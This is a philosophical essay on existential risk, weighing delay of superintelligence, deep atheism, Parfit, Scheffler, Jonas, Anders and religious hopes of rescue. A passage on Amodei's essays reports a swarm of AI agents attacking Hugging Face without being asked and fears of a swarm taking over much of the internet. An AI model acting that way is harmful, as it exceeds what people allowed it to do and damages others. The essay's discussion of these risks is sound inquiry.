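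Renunciation means giving up a technology. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Such a ban would not necessarily cause stagnation, because people could still develop vaccines, deflect asteroids and perhaps slow ageing with less powerful tools, and a later Congress could repeal the law. The ban would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if humanity could never lift it and could not realise most of its potential without superintelligence. Renouncing all new technology would be far more dangerous, for the reasons already given.

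Selective development means building protective technologies first and holding back dangerous ones. Ord's first example of a protective technology is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can detect a previously unknown virus. His second is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill germs without harming people. Both would work against natural and engineered diseases, and people would hardly have to change their behaviour. They would also reduce colds and flu, so they would be useful even without a pandemic. Above all, they would be of very little use to an attacker. Ord contrasts them with experiments that make a virus deadlier or more contagious in order to study it, which are dangerous because viruses escape from laboratories more often than most people realise.

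Other technologies are harder to classify as either protective or dangerous. For example, a rocket that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to push one towards it. Progress in biology raises a similar problem. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and the AI system AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million. This could speed up the search for treatments, but Ord worries that faster progress in biology may also create new dangers before anyone can prepare for them.

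On Bostrom's and Ord's assumptions, selective development is still the best of these policies because it keeps most of the benefits and removes some of the danger. Its weakness is that someone has to control the order in which technologies arrive. Ord saw how hard this is when Microsoft released a badly behaved chatbot in 2023 to challenge Google in search, and Google responded by reorganising its laboratories to put models into products faster.

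### Hope and alarm in Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei both places hope in AI and warns about its dangers while running Anthropic, a company that builds it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that he focused on the risks because they were "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally good future. He predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but he was very sceptical that a century's progress could fit into one year, because experiments on cells and patients take time however clever the researcher is.

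In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentioned that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he now wanted companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

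His hope and his alarm both come from his forecast that AI will keep improving. If it stopped, he would have less reason to expect either the cures or the disaster. He can therefore become more worried without becoming less hopeful.

Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He argued that such a delay would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that careful choices could make the risks very small, and that AI would be among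 the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The criticism is fair. Amodei gives good reasons to think that developers' choices affect the size of the risk, but a risk can fall a long way and still be too large. His company also has a commercial interest in concluding that it should carry on, which is a reason to want someone else to check the claim. That interest does not make him wrong, and Common Dreams reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

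### Saving people and saving the species

Bostrom recognized in 2003 that how long a delay is worth depends on whom it is for. If the goal is as many good lives as possible, humanity needs to survive, but it matters little which generation settles the stars. Someone who cares about existing people needs those people to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of some of them doing so below about 1%, and concluded that someone with this concern should care much more about speed. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence develops this earlier position, though it can look like a change of mind.

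A two-year delay of the kind Amodei has in mind would shorten humanity's future by two years out of perhaps a billion, so almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would justify it for the species. About 124 million people, or 1.5% of everyone alive, would die during those two years. If the technology would have saved all of them, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points to save more existing people than it lost. A cut of half a point would therefore be good for the species but bad for people alive today, while a cut of five points would be good for both.

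People with these different aims can therefore agree on a short delay that achieves a lot, but not on a very long one. Waiting a century would use up one ten-millionth of a billion-year future for the species, but almost everyone now alive would die before the century ended unless ordinary medical advances slowed ageing in the meantime.

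## The view that nobody will rescue us

The arithmetic of delay leaves out the possibility that something would save humanity even if people chose badly. Some people think that no god, alien civilisation or law of history would do so, and that humanity's survival therefore depends on luck and on what people do. On this view, humanity may still have the long future that Ord and Bostrom hope for, but people will have to secure it themselves.

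In February 1990, the Voyager 1 spacecraft photographed the Earth from about 6.4 billion kilometres away. The Earth appears in the image as a crescent about an eighth of a pixel in size. Reflecting on the photograph in *A Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that there is "no hint that help will come from elsewhere to save us from ourselves". He added that humans have no other world to settle on in the near future, so they have a responsibility to treat one another more kindly and to look after the Earth.

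A believer could answer that nobody should expect a photograph to reveal God's intentions. Sagan reported only a lack of evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to warn that artificial intelligence could kill everyone, went further and tried to explain why even atheists often assume that something will prevent the worst.

### An atheist who still expected rescue

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and believed in God as a child, but later put his trust in technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, an autobiographical essay on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls that he knew he could die and was reluctant to learn to drive, yet acted as if humanity could not die out.

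In about 1997, Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed that nanotechnology, which would build machines at the scale of molecules, might wipe out humanity. This hardly changed his plans, because he already wanted to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Now his aim was to build it before nanotechnology arrived. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he assumed that the AI would be too intelligent to go wrong. In late 2002 he reviewed his early proposals and concluded that carrying them out would have been fatal. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of a mistake, but had never really believed that he could make one.

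### A world that runs only on rules

Yudkowsky devised the thought experiment in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) to dispel this optimism. He starts with the God of his childhood, who would not fetch him a lemonade and might let people suffer greatly. But there were some harms this God would not allow, just as loving parents who want their toddler to become self-reliant still won't let a car hit the child. At the very least, God would never let a soul be destroyed for ever.

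Suppose somebody tries to escape this protection by programming a simulated universe in which innocent beings suffer endlessly. God could stop it by altering the computer's transistors. But what would happen next, given certain starting conditions and rules, is a mathematical question, and God could not alter the answer unless God can do what is logically impossible.

Yudkowsky's example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a cell with three living neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two stays as it was, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so Yudkowsky thinks a large enough one could contain conscious beings. The rules depend only on the cells and make no exception for innocent people. In such a world, someone like Genghis Khan could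 murder a million people, enjoy it, and live more happily than most. His victims might pray, but they would survive only if the right cells happened to be alive.

Yudkowsky then asks whether this world sounds familiar. His argument has four steps:

1. In a world where every state follows from the one before by fixed rules, whatever the rules lead to will happen.
2. The rules contain no test of how good or bad an outcome is, so an outcome's being terrible does nothing to prevent it.
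3. The actual world is like this.
4. Therefore no outcome, including human extinction, is too terrible to happen.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can rule out a disaster on the grounds that it would be too awful. The laws of physics still rule out many disasters, but for reasons unrelated to how awful they would be. The Sun, for example, cannot explode as a supernova because it has too little mass.

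The dispute with religion is about the third step, which the thought experiment does not prove. A believer can agree about what would happen in a world without God and deny that we live in one. Yudkowsky's evidence is that plagues and massacres have killed millions of people and no god intervened. This is good evidence against a God who reliably prevents great horrors, but weaker evidence against a God who would intervene only to prevent extinction, because humanity has not yet reached that point. It bears only indirectly on whether God compensates the dead, since the living cannot observe that.

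The argument works better against atheists who think extinction can't happen, because they don't believe in anyone who could forbid it. Yudkowsky says that some people treat democracy or technology as sacred, admitting that it sometimes does harm but assuming that it can never lead to disaster. He suspects the same habit in people who think the Second World War would have happened even if Hitler had never been born, because they can't accept that so many deaths depended on which sperm fertilised an egg.

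That example is less convincing. A historian might think another war was likely because of Germany's defeat in 1918 and the Depression, and might change her mind if the evidence pointed elsewhere. That would be an ordinary judgement about causes, which could be wrong without being an act of faith. The same goes for someone who has studied pandemics and concludes that none is likely to kill everyone.

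### Mistrust of nature and intelligence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), uses the term "deep atheism" for an attitude he finds in Yudkowsky's work. A shallow atheist denies that there is an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. A deep atheist also mistrusts whatever else people might rely on in God's place, above all nature and intelligence.

One argument against trusting nature is that it is cruel. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out. Timothy Treadwell, an American who lived among grizzly bears and tried to be gentle with them, was eaten by one. Carlsmith also gives a more general reason. If a perfectly good God made everything, whatever exists must be good in some way, even if nobody can see how. Without such a God, there is no reason to expect what exists to match what anybody values, and a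 match by chance is unlikely.

Shaking the box will most likely produce an arrangement that nobody cares about, rather than a bad one. But this depends on what a person values. Someone who wants only an absence of suffering should be pleased with most arrangements of sand, since sand doesn't suffer. Carlsmith adds that such reasoning is only a starting point, which a little evidence about the world can quickly overturn.

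Yudkowsky relied on intelligence when he was young, but he now mistrusts it because he thinks it helps an agent reach its goals without supplying good ones. An AI that wanted to make paperclips could understand human morality perfectly and still prefer paperclips. Some philosophers hold that reason can discover moral truths, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would find them. Carlsmith points out that this would be reassuring only if the AI also cared about those truths. People, for example, often keep money that they accept they ought to give away.

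Carlsmith does not accept every conclusion Yudkowsky draws from this attitude. An honest inquirer cannot dismiss a possibility because it is horrible, but that doesn't make it likely. Carlsmith cites the writer Kaj Sotala's point that constant vigilance takes time and energy, and that the mere possibility of danger does not justify it. Somebody could examine the evidence, find that her parents are sensible and her society competent, and reasonably relax. Carlsmith thinks the evidence of death and disease supports a good deal of mistrust, but he is less persuaded by Yudkowsky's low opinion of other people and their institutions.

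The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, objects to the name "deep atheism" because a person could believe in a loving God and still think the universe hostile, or believe in a cruel God, as C. S. Lewis feared he might have to when his wife died. Nielsen calls his own attitude "optimistic cosmism". In this view, the universe may be indifferent to people, but tiny creatures can understand their surroundings and make parts of them safe, for example through immune systems and law courts.

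Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky expresses a similar hope that people might one day put "guardrails" into the world, so that a single mistake is no longer fatal. He and Nielsen agree that protection is possible even though nobody has promised it. But Nielsen finds his optimism harder to maintain, because the same freedom to understand and reshape the world might let every civilisation discover a technology that destroys it.

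### How much there is to lose

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Today, that war would kill about 8.1 billion people and leave about 80 million alive. If the war killed everyone, those 80 million would make up only 1% of the dead.

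Parfit believed that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If this whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. Extinction would prevent the rest of that history, which the survivors of the less deadly war might still continue.

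Parfit says two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would regret the loss of all the happy lives that could have been lived. Others, who care little about the total but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of future achievements in these areas.

Parfit expected some of the greatest progress to come in non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. He thought belief in God had earlier "prevented the free development of moral reasoning". Michael Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics*, disputes this. Western Christianity has mostly taught that people can recognise what is good through their own reason, which is why Catholic thinkers felt free to borrow so much from Aristotle. Rosen also notes that secular people disagree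 with one another about justice and about life and death. The criticism weakens Parfit's history but not his point about extinction, because if ethics has much further to go, extinction would prevent that progress regardless of what caused the earlier delay.

Parfit's ranking depends on the assumptions that the surviving 1% could rebuild after the war and that nothing would bring humanity back if everyone died. Xenophanes, who thought that humans reappear after every flood, could have regarded even a war that killed everyone as an interruption. So could a Christian who expects God to raise the dead and renew the Earth.

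### What effort is worth without a rescuer

A simple formula shows how much such beliefs matter. Suppose a programme makes some catastrophe less likely. Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe without the programme or any rescue, *d* the amount by which the programme lowers that chance, and *L* the loss the catastrophe would cause. Let *q* be the probability that a rescuer would have prevented the catastrophe anyway, and *c* the share of the loss that somebody would make good afterwards.

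Without the programme, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*L*. With it, the expected loss is (*p* − *d*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*L*. The programme is worth the difference:

*d*(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*L*

Belief in divine prevention therefore raises *q*, while belief in repair or compensation raises *c*. The table shows the value of a programme that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point (*d* = 0.01).

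| Expectation | *q* | *c* | Worth of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue of any kind | 0 | 0 | 0.01*L* |
| Prevention is 90% likely | 0.9 | 0 | 0.001*L* |
| Somebody will make good 90% of the loss | 0 | 0.9 | 0.001*L* |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001*L* |
| Prevention is certain | 1 | any | 0 |

Someone who thought rescue 90% likely and then stops believing in it should value the programme ten times as highly as before. Whether this changes her decision depends on the cost. A programme that costs as much as losing 0.0005*L* was worth funding all along, one that costs 0.005*L* is worth funding only after she loses her belief, and one that costs 0.05*L* is never worth funding. This restates Sotala's point about vigilance, since even a person who expects no rescue can spend too much on safety.

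The value of *c* depends on what *L* includes. Everlasting life might make up for everything the victims of a catastrophe lost, which could make *c* close to 1 on a person-affecting view. But everlasting life would not create the later generations whose lives and achievements matter so much in Parfit's comparison, so anyone who counts them should set *c* lower.

Extra effort is also worthwhile only if it can work. Yudkowsky remarks that a twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to avoid annihilation at death. If Yudkowsky is right, the peasant had no rescuer, but *d* was also zero, so extra effort would have been worth nothing. If nobody is coming to help, people have more reason to look for something that works, but they may not find it.

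### When expecting rescue makes less difference

Effort to prevent extinction is worthless only if rescue is completely certain. A large loss can justify a great deal of effort even for someone who thinks rescue very likely. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that God would prevent human extinction, and counts only the eight billion people now alive. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would still save 800,000 lives in expectation. For an unbeliever, the same calculation gives 80 million. But if the believer also cares about future generations, her *L* may be more than a hundred times larger than his, which would give her more reason to act than he has.

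The formula also assumes that rescue is equally likely whether or not people make the effort. Fedorov would have rejected this, because he expected God to work through human beings. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, effort lowers it to 19%, and there is then a 90% chance that God will prevent the catastrophe, but only if people have made the effort. The expected loss is 0.2*L* without effort and 0.19 × 0.1 × *L*, or 0.019*L*, with it. Effort therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.181*L*, about 18 times as much as it would if no rescue were possible.

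Even if effort raised the chance of rescue only from 89% to 90%, it would be worth 0.003*L*, three times as much as when the chance is 90% with or without effort. Many believers think God helps people who try to help themselves, and they can therefore reject the discount for rescue or even reverse it.

Technological rescue can enter *q* just as divine rescue can. Someone might care less about preventing pandemics because she expects AI to cure every disease, or less about carbon emissions because she expects engineers to remove the carbon later. These rescues would need human work, but if she expects other people to do it, her own effort won't affect the chance of success. She can then discount her effort just as she would if she expected a miracle. This reasoning is about what effort is worth to people who expect rescue, and only observation can show how hard they actually try.

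Expecting rescue does not always make people idle. The young Yudkowsky expected AI to protect humanity from nanotechnology, so he saw little value in caution and a great deal in building the AI quickly. If his later judgement of his designs is correct, that AI was itself dangerous, and his effort would have increased the chance of catastrophe, which makes *d* negative in the formula.

The absence of a rescuer also does not show that humanity is worth saving. If the future would contain far more misery than good, extinction would prevent a greater evil, so *L* would be negative and preventing extinction would do harm. Lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0 would make that harm ten times as great.

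### Whether anything would matter enough to save

Some Christians argue that an atheist cannot have such a reason. The American philosopher William Lane Craig claims that "ultimately nothing really matters if there is no God", as a reader quotes him in Reasonable Faith's *Is Life Absurd Without God*. Craig thinks a life needs both God and immortality to have ultimate meaning. If he is right, a person who stops believing in God should set *L* to zero along with *q*, and effort is then worth nothing, however unlikely rescue is.

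But Craig allows that people without God can have "subsidiary purposes and conditional values", and these may be enough. Scientific American quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's reply that torture matters to the victims and their families, whether or not it makes any difference to the universe. The same is true of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people. Parfit similarly argues that if a falling rock is about to kill you and you want to live, you have a reason to move. He admits that this may not be a moral reason, but it shows that reasons for acting exist and that people can recognise one without first settling whether God exists.

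*On God and Our Ultimate Purpose* rejects Craig's standard itself. It develops an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to argue that the concept of an ultimate purpose is incoherent, so even God could not supply one. The philosopher Bernard Williams also dismissed the idea of cosmic significance, calling it "a relic of a world not yet thoroughly disenchanted", according to Aeon's *Just a recent blip in the cosmos, are humans insignificant* (2017). On his view, a person who misses cosmic significance is still judging the world by a standard that made sense only when people believed in God.

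Some who reject Craig's conclusion still take the worry seriously. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that it makes sense to ask whether humans matter on a cosmic scale, and that this worry is different from thinking that nothing has value at all. The answer might even be that they do matter, since humans are, as Moynihan stressed, the only beings known to judge anything good or bad. But *Anybody out there* (2016), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, points out that if the universe is full of other civilisations, human extinction would be "no more than a sad footnote". Nobody knows whether other civilisations exist, but either way humanity's importance would not come from God.

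In *Why Depress People*, Craig also explains that he offers the absurdity of a godless life as a motive for people to search, not as proof of God. This is sensible, because a belief can be false even if its falsity would be terrible. Carlsmith makes this objection to people who defend religion or objective morality by warning that life would be meaningless without it. They treat an unbearable conclusion as if something prevented it from being true, which is what Yudkowsky accused his younger self of doing.

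Craig's view also makes it hard to explain why people should work to prevent a catastrophe. If God guarantees that justice will eventually be done, whatever people do, then *c* is close to 1, at least for those who would die in a catastrophe, and preventing their deaths seems to achieve little that lasts. A believer can answer that God commands people to protect one another, or that doing so is good in itself. But then something other than the final outcome matters, and an atheist can value it too.

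These replies do not all support the same value for *L*. Kagan's reply shows that killing everyone now alive would be a terrible loss, because it would matter to them, but not that killing the last 1% would be worse than killing the first 99%. That claim, like Bostrom's ten million years, depends on counting people who would never exist.

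## Secular views that value survival without promising salvation

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people alive now depend on people who don't exist yet, and so have a reason to care about them. His argument doesn't rely on adding up the value of future lives or on technology perfecting the world, and he doesn't believe in life after death. Several other secular thinkers also want humanity to continue even if nobody ever abolishes death or suffering, though they disagree about why.

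### Why the living need the unborn

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would dismiss this on the grounds that they wouldn't be there to see it, and that most would be horrified, partly because their children and friends would die early.

To remove those early deaths, Scheffler borrows a second case from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for 25 years. Everyone can still live a normal lifespan, but humanity will end with them. Like James, he expects widespread apathy and despair. Cancer researchers would have little reason to continue, since a cure might take decades and would then help few people. Writers would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a tradition would know it was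 about to end. Scheffler suspects, with less confidence, that even a good meal or a novel would lose some of its appeal. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a great deal.

If Scheffler is right, people are less selfish than they seem. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertile world people also die at normal ages, and the only difference is that nobody replaces them. Since people would regard this as a catastrophe, he concludes that in one respect the survival of strangers matters more to them than their own. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested asking people whether they would rather die sooner and have humanity survive, or live to old age and have humanity die with them. Anyone who would choose to die sooner cares about more than the expected years of life that Bostrom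 counts in his model of superintelligence.

Scheffler's evidence is a novel and some thought experiments, and he admits that he is speculating. People in the infertile world might despair only because nobody would look after them in old age, though he doubts that robot carers would relieve their despair. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought that people might go on valuing whatever they already valued for its own sake. That is a good reason to doubt the claim about meals and novels, but not the claim about cancer researchers, whose work is valued mainly for its future benefits.

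### How long a future people need

Humanity will die out eventually, so some generation will be the last. If each generation's activities are worthwhile only when the next generation's are, then the last generation's activities aren't worthwhile, and neither are those of any generation before it, including ours. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, compared this to a Ponzi scheme. In the lectures that became the book, Scheffler had already suggested that people don't seem to need humanity to be immortal, only to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after they die. He isn't sure they have a reason for this, and suspects that they can't think clearly about billions of years.

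But there is a reason if the dependence is only partial. Suppose that half the value of a generation's activities depends on how worthwhile the next generation's are. Let *v*ₖ be the value for a generation with *k* generations after it, where 1 is the full value. Then

*v*ₖ = ½ + ½*v*ₖ₋₁, with *v*₀ = ½, which gives *v*ₖ = 1 − (½)ᵏ⁺¹.

The last generation gets 50% of the full value, the one before it 75%, and one with nine generations still to come 99.9%. The figure of one half is invented, but with any fraction below one, the loss shrinks the further a generation is from the end. Every generation's value would fall to zero only if it depended entirely on the next generation's.

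On Scheffler's argument, nine more generations, or perhaps 250 years, would give people alive now nearly everything they need from the future. A billion years would add almost nothing for them, and nobody would need to settle other stars. But people living 250 years from now would also want successors, so there would never be a good time for humanity to end. The argument therefore supports humanity's continued survival but, unlike Bostrom's in *Astronomical Waste*, gives nobody a reason to value the future's total size.

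### Jonas and the duty to continue

Scheffler bases his argument on what people care about, so it has little force for a generation that is happy to be the last. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught at the New School in New York, thought even such a generation would have a duty to continue humanity.

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In the chorus, people plough the Earth year after year but cannot wear her out. While this seemed true, people could limit morality to how neighbours treat one another and leave distant consequences to chance, fate or providence. Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, accumulate and are often irreversible, and it lets people do things whose results they cannot predict. Jonas concludes that people now have a duty to learn what their actions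 will do, and to admit how much they don't know.

Jonas proposed a new moral rule, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in Transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, 2023). He modelled it on Kant's instruction to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. He thought Kant's rule was inadequate because a generation could agree, without contradicting itself, to enjoy everything and leave no successors. The word "genuine" means that survival alone is not enough. Bernal's human zoo would keep the old species alive, but Jonas wanted to preserve people who can take responsibility for what they do.

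Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, bases the duty to ensure humanity's survival on metaphysics rather than religion. He argues that living things have purposes, that it is good for purposes to exist, and that nature has produced humans, who can be responsible for them. This argument is the weakest part of his case, because nature has also produced many species that have since gone extinct, and what nature tends to do doesn't establish what people ought to preserve. People can still accept the duty, but they may have to do so without proof.

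Jonas also proposed a rule that when forecasts disagree about something that could destroy humanity, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He argued that humanity can do without a great improvement but cannot recover from its destruction, and that nobody has the right to stake everyone's existence. This rule would forbid Bostrom's gamble on superintelligence at odds far better than 96%. Bostrom's patient will certainly die without the operation, but humanity could survive for a very long time without superintelligence.

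Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost everything, because somebody can make a frightening forecast about any choice, including doing nothing. It works better if people compare the worst credible forecast for each option. Suppose optimists think a technology has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and pessimists think 10%, while even the most pessimistic experts put the risk of doing without it at 1%. Under the rule, people should then do without it. If the technology were the only defence against something with a 20% chance of killing everyone, they should build it.

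A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's reply that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. In *The Heuristics of Fear*, Jonas hoped that people would act on his warnings and so make them untrue. But this reasoning could excuse any failed prediction, including one that was simply wrong, unless someone checks whether the danger was real. In 1974, for example, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments later restricted the gases, and scientists have since confirmed the danger by measuring both the damage and the start of a recovery.

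### Anders and the end with nothing after it

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that most people could not imagine the disaster they needed to prevent. His Cold War essay *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (Anders, 2019), which appeared in English long after his death, describes a "naked apocalypse", an end with no kingdom of God or better society to follow. Christians had expected a kingdom after the catastrophe, while believers in progress expected to reach one without a catastrophe because they thought the world was bound to improve. Even the nihilists, who wanted to destroy God and morality, assumed that the world itself would survive.

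Anders argued that nuclear weapons gave people a new kind of responsibility. Earlier believers thought God might end the world because of human sin, but in a nuclear war people would end it themselves. People cannot forget how to make the bomb, so they can only keep postponing the end, and Anders warned them not to assume that it would never come.

The record since Hiroshima supports his warning. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been about 1 in 4,600. At 1% a year it would have been 45%, and at 0.1% a year 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore strong evidence against a 10% annual risk, but they do little to show whether the risk is closer to 1% or 0.1%. Even at 0.1% a year, nuclear war would become more likely than not within about 700 years.

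Anders is less convincing about the past. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes a 1957 passage in which he says that, with nobody left to tell them apart, the nothingness before humanity and the nothingness after it will "melt into one single nothingness". But it will still be true that Mozart wrote his operas, even if nobody is left to remember them. Scheffler claims, more modestly and more plausibly, that the end of humanity would mean that some earlier work, such as a half-finished search for a cure, had been wasted.

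### Living without a guarantee

Brewer (2026) writes in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* that philosophers of existential risk are rediscovering Anders. Some scholars use him and related thinkers to criticise that field. Hecker (2018) argues in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* that existential risk researchers turn the future of humanity into a technical optimisation problem, and so neglect older debates about technology and human agency.

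*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes existential risk researchers for never discussing what "existential" means. Existentialist philosophers start from the lives of individuals who know they will die and have no guarantee that their lives mean anything. Kierkegaard imagined generations replacing one another like leaves in a forest, and thought that only Christian faith could save people from that emptiness. Nietzsche imagined clever animals who invent knowledge and die when their star cools, but still thought life worth affirming. The chapter takes from Heidegger the idea that people care about the world and one another before they have any theory of why they should.

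On this reading, Bostrom is wrong to treat mortality as a defect that technology should remove. People can get better at living and dying together "without veering toward either salvation or apocalypse". This is a reasonable attitude to a danger that nobody can eliminate, though the chapter acknowledges that philosophy alone won't stop a catastrophe. It is less convincing as an objection to longer lives, because people who lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, would still be mortal and have to decide what to care about.

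In *Straw Dogs* (2002), the British philosopher John Gray argues that scientific knowledge accumulates, but that later generations can lose ethical and political gains such as greater kindness and freedom. He adds that new knowledge helps cruel people as much as kind ones. Gray also denies that humanity can take charge of its future, because there is no such agent as "humanity", only billions of people with conflicting needs. If he is right, Ord's hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power is an illusion.

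Some moral gains have lasted a long time. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and no country's law now allows one person to own another. Gray could answer that two centuries is not long and that the Nazi and Soviet governments put millions of people into forced labour. His argument is strong against the belief that progress is inevitable, but much weaker against the belief that people can sometimes make lasting improvements. It also gives a practical reason to prefer protections that would still work under a bad government. But Gray does not think the human species is obviously worth preserving, and he expects the Earth to recover once humans are gone.

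### A painless extinction

In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes two views of why extinction would be bad. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On a "further-loss view", it is also bad because of what humanity would lose by ceasing to exist. Bostrom holds a further-loss view, as did Parfit, who said that killing the last 1% would be much worse than killing the first 99%. A nuclear war would be bad on both views, so the difference between them is clearest when extinction involves no suffering.

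| How humanity ends | Equivalence view | Further-loss view that counts possible lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies instantly in their sleep | Bad, because eight billion people lose the rest of their lives | Far worse, because all later lives are lost too |
| Everyone becomes infertile | Bad, because of the grief and despair | Far worse, for the same reason |
| Everyone happily chooses not to have children | Not bad | Almost as bad as the other two |

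Scheffler's account can explain why infertility would be terrible without counting anyone who is never born. The despair would harm people who already exist, so even someone with an equivalence view could count that harm as part of how extinction happens.

If everyone died in their sleep, there would be no time for despair, but Scheffler thinks the loss would not depend only on what people know. Suppose a drug could make people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity would survive. Their work might feel worthwhile again, but he expects that most people, before taking the drug, would think the work was still pointless. If they are right, an extinction that nobody foresaw would also make some people's work worth less than they had believed. This further loss is to people who have lived, however, and it is tiny compared with Bostrom's trillions of missing lives.

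The happy choice divides these thinkers more sharply. Scheffler would probably doubt that people could stay happy, but if they did, his argument would give them little reason to change their minds. Jonas would say they were doing wrong, because he held that humanity as a whole has no right to commit suicide, even if an individual may have one. The philosopher James Lenman takes a position in between. According to Scheffler, Lenman argues that humans will die out some day anyway, so the timing makes no difference from an impersonal point of view, but that each generation has its own reasons to prefer that it happen later.

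Many people would find this quiet ending sad without thinking that anyone had done wrong. They would object if a government forced people to have children to prevent it. An equivalence view easily explains that objection. Someone who thinks the lost future is a terrible loss can also accept the objection, since it may be wrong to prevent a loss by force, but the greater she thinks the loss is, the harder it is to explain why force would be wrong.

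### Whether these views ask for too little

Someone who agrees with Bostrom could object that Scheffler and Jonas ignore almost everything at stake. Suppose humanity must choose between two policies. One guarantees another 1,000 years of decent life and then extinction. The other has a 50% chance of a billion equally decent years and a 50% chance of killing everyone now. The gamble offers 500 million expected years, half a million times as many as the safe policy. Jonas's rule forbids the gamble. By the formula used earlier, the safe policy gives people alive now practically everything they need from the future, while the gamble gives them a 50% chance of losing that and their lives.

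Defenders of the safe policy can argue that survival needs no utopia to justify it. People who love their children, their language or their work already have a reason to want others to carry on after them, just as a town has reason to keep its school open even if the pupils will never build a perfect society. This case for survival is also more robust, because those reasons would still apply if humanity had only a few more centuries, whereas Bostrom's totals are enormous only if humanity becomes far safer than it is now.

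But this defence shows only that an ordinary future is worth having, and a much longer one could still be better. If humanity could have a billion good years instead of 1,000 at no extra risk, it would be strange not to care which it got. Scheffler doesn't defend such indifference. He thinks people would have no objection to humanity lasting for ever, but don't insist on it. On his view, people can welcome a vast future if it comes, but have little reason to risk the next few centuries for it.

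## Religious views: divine rescue and human duty

Scheffler and Jonas give people reasons to want humanity to survive, but no assurance that it will. Many religious believers think they have that assurance because they expect God to look after humanity's future. They disagree about whether God's care rules out extinction and about how much he has left for people to do.

### The case for trust

In Genesis, God floods the earth, spares Noah and his family, and promises that a flood will never again destroy all life. He also says that seedtime and harvest will continue as long as the earth lasts. A believer can reasonably infer that God wants humanity to continue. But the promise covers only floods, and according to the Second Letter of Peter, which recalls the same flood, God will next destroy the world by fire.

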